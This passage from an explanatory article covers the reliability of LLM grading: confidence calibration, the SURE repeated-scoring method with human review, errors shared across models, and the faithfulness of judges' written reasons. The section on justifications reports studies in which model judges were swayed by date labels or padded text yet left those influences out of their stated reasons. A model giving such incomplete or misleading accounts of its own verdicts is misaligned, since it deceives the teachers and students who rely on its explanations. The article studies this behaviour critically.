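Vasquez Ferrer's team recommend stated confidence, which had the lowest ECE and takes only one request. But much of its advantage may come from how they converted the signals to percentages. Five matching verdicts count as 100 per cent confidence, so a model that is right 75 per cent of the time and always repeats its verdict has an ECE of 25 points. If the same model wrote "8" out of 10 after every verdict, which converts to 78 per cent, its ECE would be only 3 points, even though a constant score can't separate right verdicts from wrong ones. The AUC figures are a fairer comparison, and they are poor for all three signals.

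The practical benefit was therefore small. A teacher might want to leave the most confident verdicts unchecked, provided that no more than 10 per cent of them are wrong. Using the confidence stated by the larger models, the teacher could have skipped 31 per cent of the verdicts on short science answers, but only 4 per cent of those on long chemistry answers. Using agreement among five verdicts instead, the teacher could have skipped less than 1 per cent in every collection. A history essay is more like the long chemistry answers than the short science answers.

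Intuitive thresholds also fail. Of the stated confidences and token probabilities, 86 per cent were above 0.8, so a rule such as "check anything below 0.5" would flag almost nothing. The teacher would do better to check the verdicts with the lowest figures in the range that the grader actually produces.

Rao and Callison-Burch also tested two decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. One of them, Jev, gave well-calibrated probabilities on two sets of yes/no criteria, one of which came from the same chemistry collection. On graded scales, both models' confidence helped to identify their errors on six of seven sets. A chat assistant doesn't provide these probabilities, but an office that classifies thousands of documents could use a decision model through its own software.

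A builder can't assume that a newer chat model will state its confidence more accurately. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested leading models on general questions, found that calibration usually improved with model size and more reasoning, but not always with newer models. In the grading study, though, gpt-oss-120b's ECE varied by less than one point across reasoning levels.

A builder can correct overconfidence with an anchor set. If verdicts given with "90 per cent" confidence were right only 70 per cent of the time on essays the teacher has marked, the teacher can read 90 as 70 from then on. According to *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), studies commonly conclude that raw confidence needs such a correction. The correction lowers the ECE but seldom improves the AUC, because it mostly leaves the verdicts in the same order of confidence.

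### Sending the uncertain cases to a person

In *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2026) tested SURE, their method for combining repeated scoring with human marking. They used the answers of 46 students to 130 questions in a programming course for psychology students at the University of Amsterdam. The questions included coding exercises and open questions about science and psychology. Each answer could earn 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the rubrics listed deductions for particular faults.

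Three small models (GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-5 nano and gpt-oss-20b) each scored every answer 20 times. SURE takes the most common score as the result and its share of the 20 as the certainty. If an answer gets 0.75 twelve times, 0.5 five times and 1 three times, the result is 0.75 with a certainty of 0.6. Any result with a certainty below 0.7 goes to a person. The researchers chose that threshold using the first assignment and kept it fixed for the other four, so only those four test it fairly.

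SURE worked best when the researchers pooled the scores of all three models. The table compares the students' grades, on the Dutch ten-point scale, with the range of grades the human graders gave.

| Assignment | Grades in the human range, models alone | Grades in the human range, with SURE | Largest miss, models alone | Largest miss, with SURE | Human marking time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
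| 2 | 56% | 91% | 1.4 | 0.4 | 55% to 58% |
| 3 | 26% | 89% | 1.8 | 0.3 | 44% to 50% |
| 4 | 54% | 91% | 3.2 | 0.4 | 26% to 29% |
| 5 | 48% | 85% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 45% to 46% |

The biggest benefit was to individual students. On assignment 4, the typical grade from the models alone was within 0.3 points of the human range, but one student's was 3.2 points too low. The researchers estimate that SURE scored single answers correctly about 93 per cent of the time, compared with 91 to 95 per cent for the four human graders.

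Each of the three people who graded all four assignments would have saved about 46 per cent of their time. For one of them, marking would have taken just under 7 hours instead of about 12½. The study's abstract gives savings of 40 to 90 per cent, but the highest figures come from the first assignment, where the researchers had tuned the thresholds, or from single models that let more errors through. With gpt-oss-20b alone, for example, SURE saved 78 to 87 per cent of the time on the later assignments, but only 52 to 80 per cent of the grades fell in the human range.

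The test simulated human regrading. Four of the researchers had already marked the answers, and whenever SURE flagged an answer for a person to regrade, the researchers used one of those scores, picked at random. They also used the same scores to determine the correct score, which favours any method that uses them. The graders had never seen the models' scores or reasons, whereas a teacher who sees "0.75, because the code runs but lacks comments" before regrading may be more inclined to agree.

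In a later analysis, Korthals and colleagues replaced the small models with GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Codestral, a model for writing code. Each scored every answer seven times. With a single GPT-5 score per answer, 34 of the 46 course grades fell within the human range. With SURE, GPT-5 alone raised this to 40 and saved 93 per cent of the grading time, while the three models together raised it to 44 and saved about 40 per cent. The researchers suggest that strong reasoning models might make human review unnecessary, but relying on single GPT-5 scores would leave 12 students with grades outside the human range, though none by more than half a point.

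Agreement was useful here but did badly in the test by Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, which used five verdicts from one model on a yes/no question and so left little room for disagreement. SURE had 20 scores on a five-level scale, and the best results came from mixing models. Korthals's team themselves found agreement within a single model informative but unreliable.

SURE is impractical to copy by hand, because running 30 essays 20 times each would take 600 chats. Running each essay three times would take 90. With totals out of 20, the teacher also needs a different rule for choosing which essays to read, because the share of matching scores is the same for 12, 12 and 13 as for 12, 12 and 17. It would be more sensible to read every essay whose totals differ by more than two points or fall on both sides of the pass mark.

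### Errors that never raise a flag

If a model gives an answer the same wrong score 20 times out of 20, its certainty is 1 and SURE accepts the score. The same problem occurs when a grader is too severe in every session. Korthals and colleagues report that wrong scores often had unanimous or nearly unanimous support.

Unanimous errors can be common. Vasquez Ferrer's team found that their models' majority verdicts were right about 75 per cent of the time, yet the five verdicts differed in only 10.6 per cent of cases. Even if every split decision was wrong, more than half of the errors must have come from unanimous votes.

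Some repeated errors start in the rubric, because a model can take a rule too literally in every session. In the Amsterdam course, one rubric deducted a point if the student didn't "explicitly" mention division by zero, and GPT-4o often penalised students who had made the point in other words. With that wording, 45 per cent of the scores for the question were wrong. After the researchers changed the rule to accept any explanation that you can't divide by zero, 14 per cent were wrong. They also used different models the second time, so the new wording may not explain all of the improvement.

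Adding a different model helps if it makes different mistakes. That is probably why the mixed group in the later SURE analysis beat GPT-5, although its two other members were much weaker graders. But models share many errors. Rao and Callison-Burch took the verdicts on which Jev was most confidently wrong and checked what three chat models had said about the same work. The chat models gave the same wrong answer 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent if the errors had been independent. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5 and 48 per cent. A teacher who runs the same rubric in both ChatGPT and Gemini will therefore catch some errors but miss those that both models make. Unless the teacher first adjusts each model's scores for severity, a constant difference between the two could also flag most of the class.

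The only sure way to find shared errors is for a person to mark a random sample of the work that nothing has flagged. A small sample proves little. If a teacher checks 20 unflagged essays from a large cohort and finds no wrong verdicts, the true error rate among unflagged essays could still be as high as 14 per cent. If the teacher checks 60 and finds none, the limit falls to 5 per cent.

### What a written justification is worth

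A model judge's reasons can sound convincing and still omit something that changed its verdict. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), researchers told model judges that one of two texts was new (2025) and the other old (1950), then swapped the labels. On one set of texts, the swap moved GPT-4o's verdicts by 16 percentage points towards whichever text had the newer date, and Gemini's by 4. The judges' written justifications never mentioned the labels. A larger follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), found that open models occasionally acknowledged such cues. Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini mentioned them less often, although they were no less biased by them.

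The order in which a model writes its reasons and its scores seems to matter. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had five small open models compare pairs of summaries. They then padded one summary in each pair with redundant text to see whether the judges would come to prefer it. The judges worked in one of three ways:

| Procedure | Verdicts that moved towards the padded summary |
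|---|---|
| Give a verdict and a brief explanation | 4% to 11% |
| Reason through four criteria, then decide | 9% to 14% |
| Write notes with quotations, then score from those notes alone | 0% to 2% |

Reasoning through the criteria didn't by itself stop the judges from being swayed by padding, and may have given them more opportunities to praise it as detail. Recording the evidence before scoring worked much better, although judges that did so also declared more ties. The study covers only summaries and gives no margins of error. A teacher can imitate the evidence-first procedure by asking for quotations and notes on each criterion in one message, then for scores based only on those notes in the next.

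A justification can also be true but incomplete. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, had 20 models explain why a rule system had refused requests, such as applications for public housing, many of them for more than one reason. One family had too much in assets and also owned a suitable home, and either fact was enough to bar it. Gemma 4 12B mentioned only the assets, so a family that followed its explanation would reduce them, apply again and be refused again. Of the 17,859 explanations that fully covered at least one true reason, 37 per cent left out something else the person would have to change to reverse the decision. The five leading commercial models did much better, and their explanations included everything needed in 92 to 99 per cent of cases.

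The models in that study were explaining a program's decisions, so it doesn't show how a model reaches its own verdicts. But the same gap can appear in feedback on an essay. A history student might score 3, 2, 3 and 2, for a total of 10, and be told that the essay failed because its evidence was thin. The student raises the evidence score to 3 and fails again with 11. Asking for every rule behind a refusal helped every open model that had room to improve, so the teacher could ask the grader to list every criterion on which the essay lost marks.

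Checking whether the reasons are accurate won't reveal this kind of omission. When Arunkumar V asked model judges whether the stated reasons were correct, they approved nearly every explanation. A strong judge did spot the failures when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. A teacher can likewise ask whether the essay would pass if the student fixed everything listed in the feedback.

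It is less clear whether fluent reasons lead people to accept wrong scores. None of these studies compared how often teachers accepted a wrong score with and without a justification. The nearest evidence is from Kim and Khashabi, who found that models accepted wrong answers more readily when the answers came with detailed reasoning. People may respond differently, particularly teachers who know the subject. Until someone tests this, a teacher who reviews a doubtful essay should score it before reading the grader's score and reasons.
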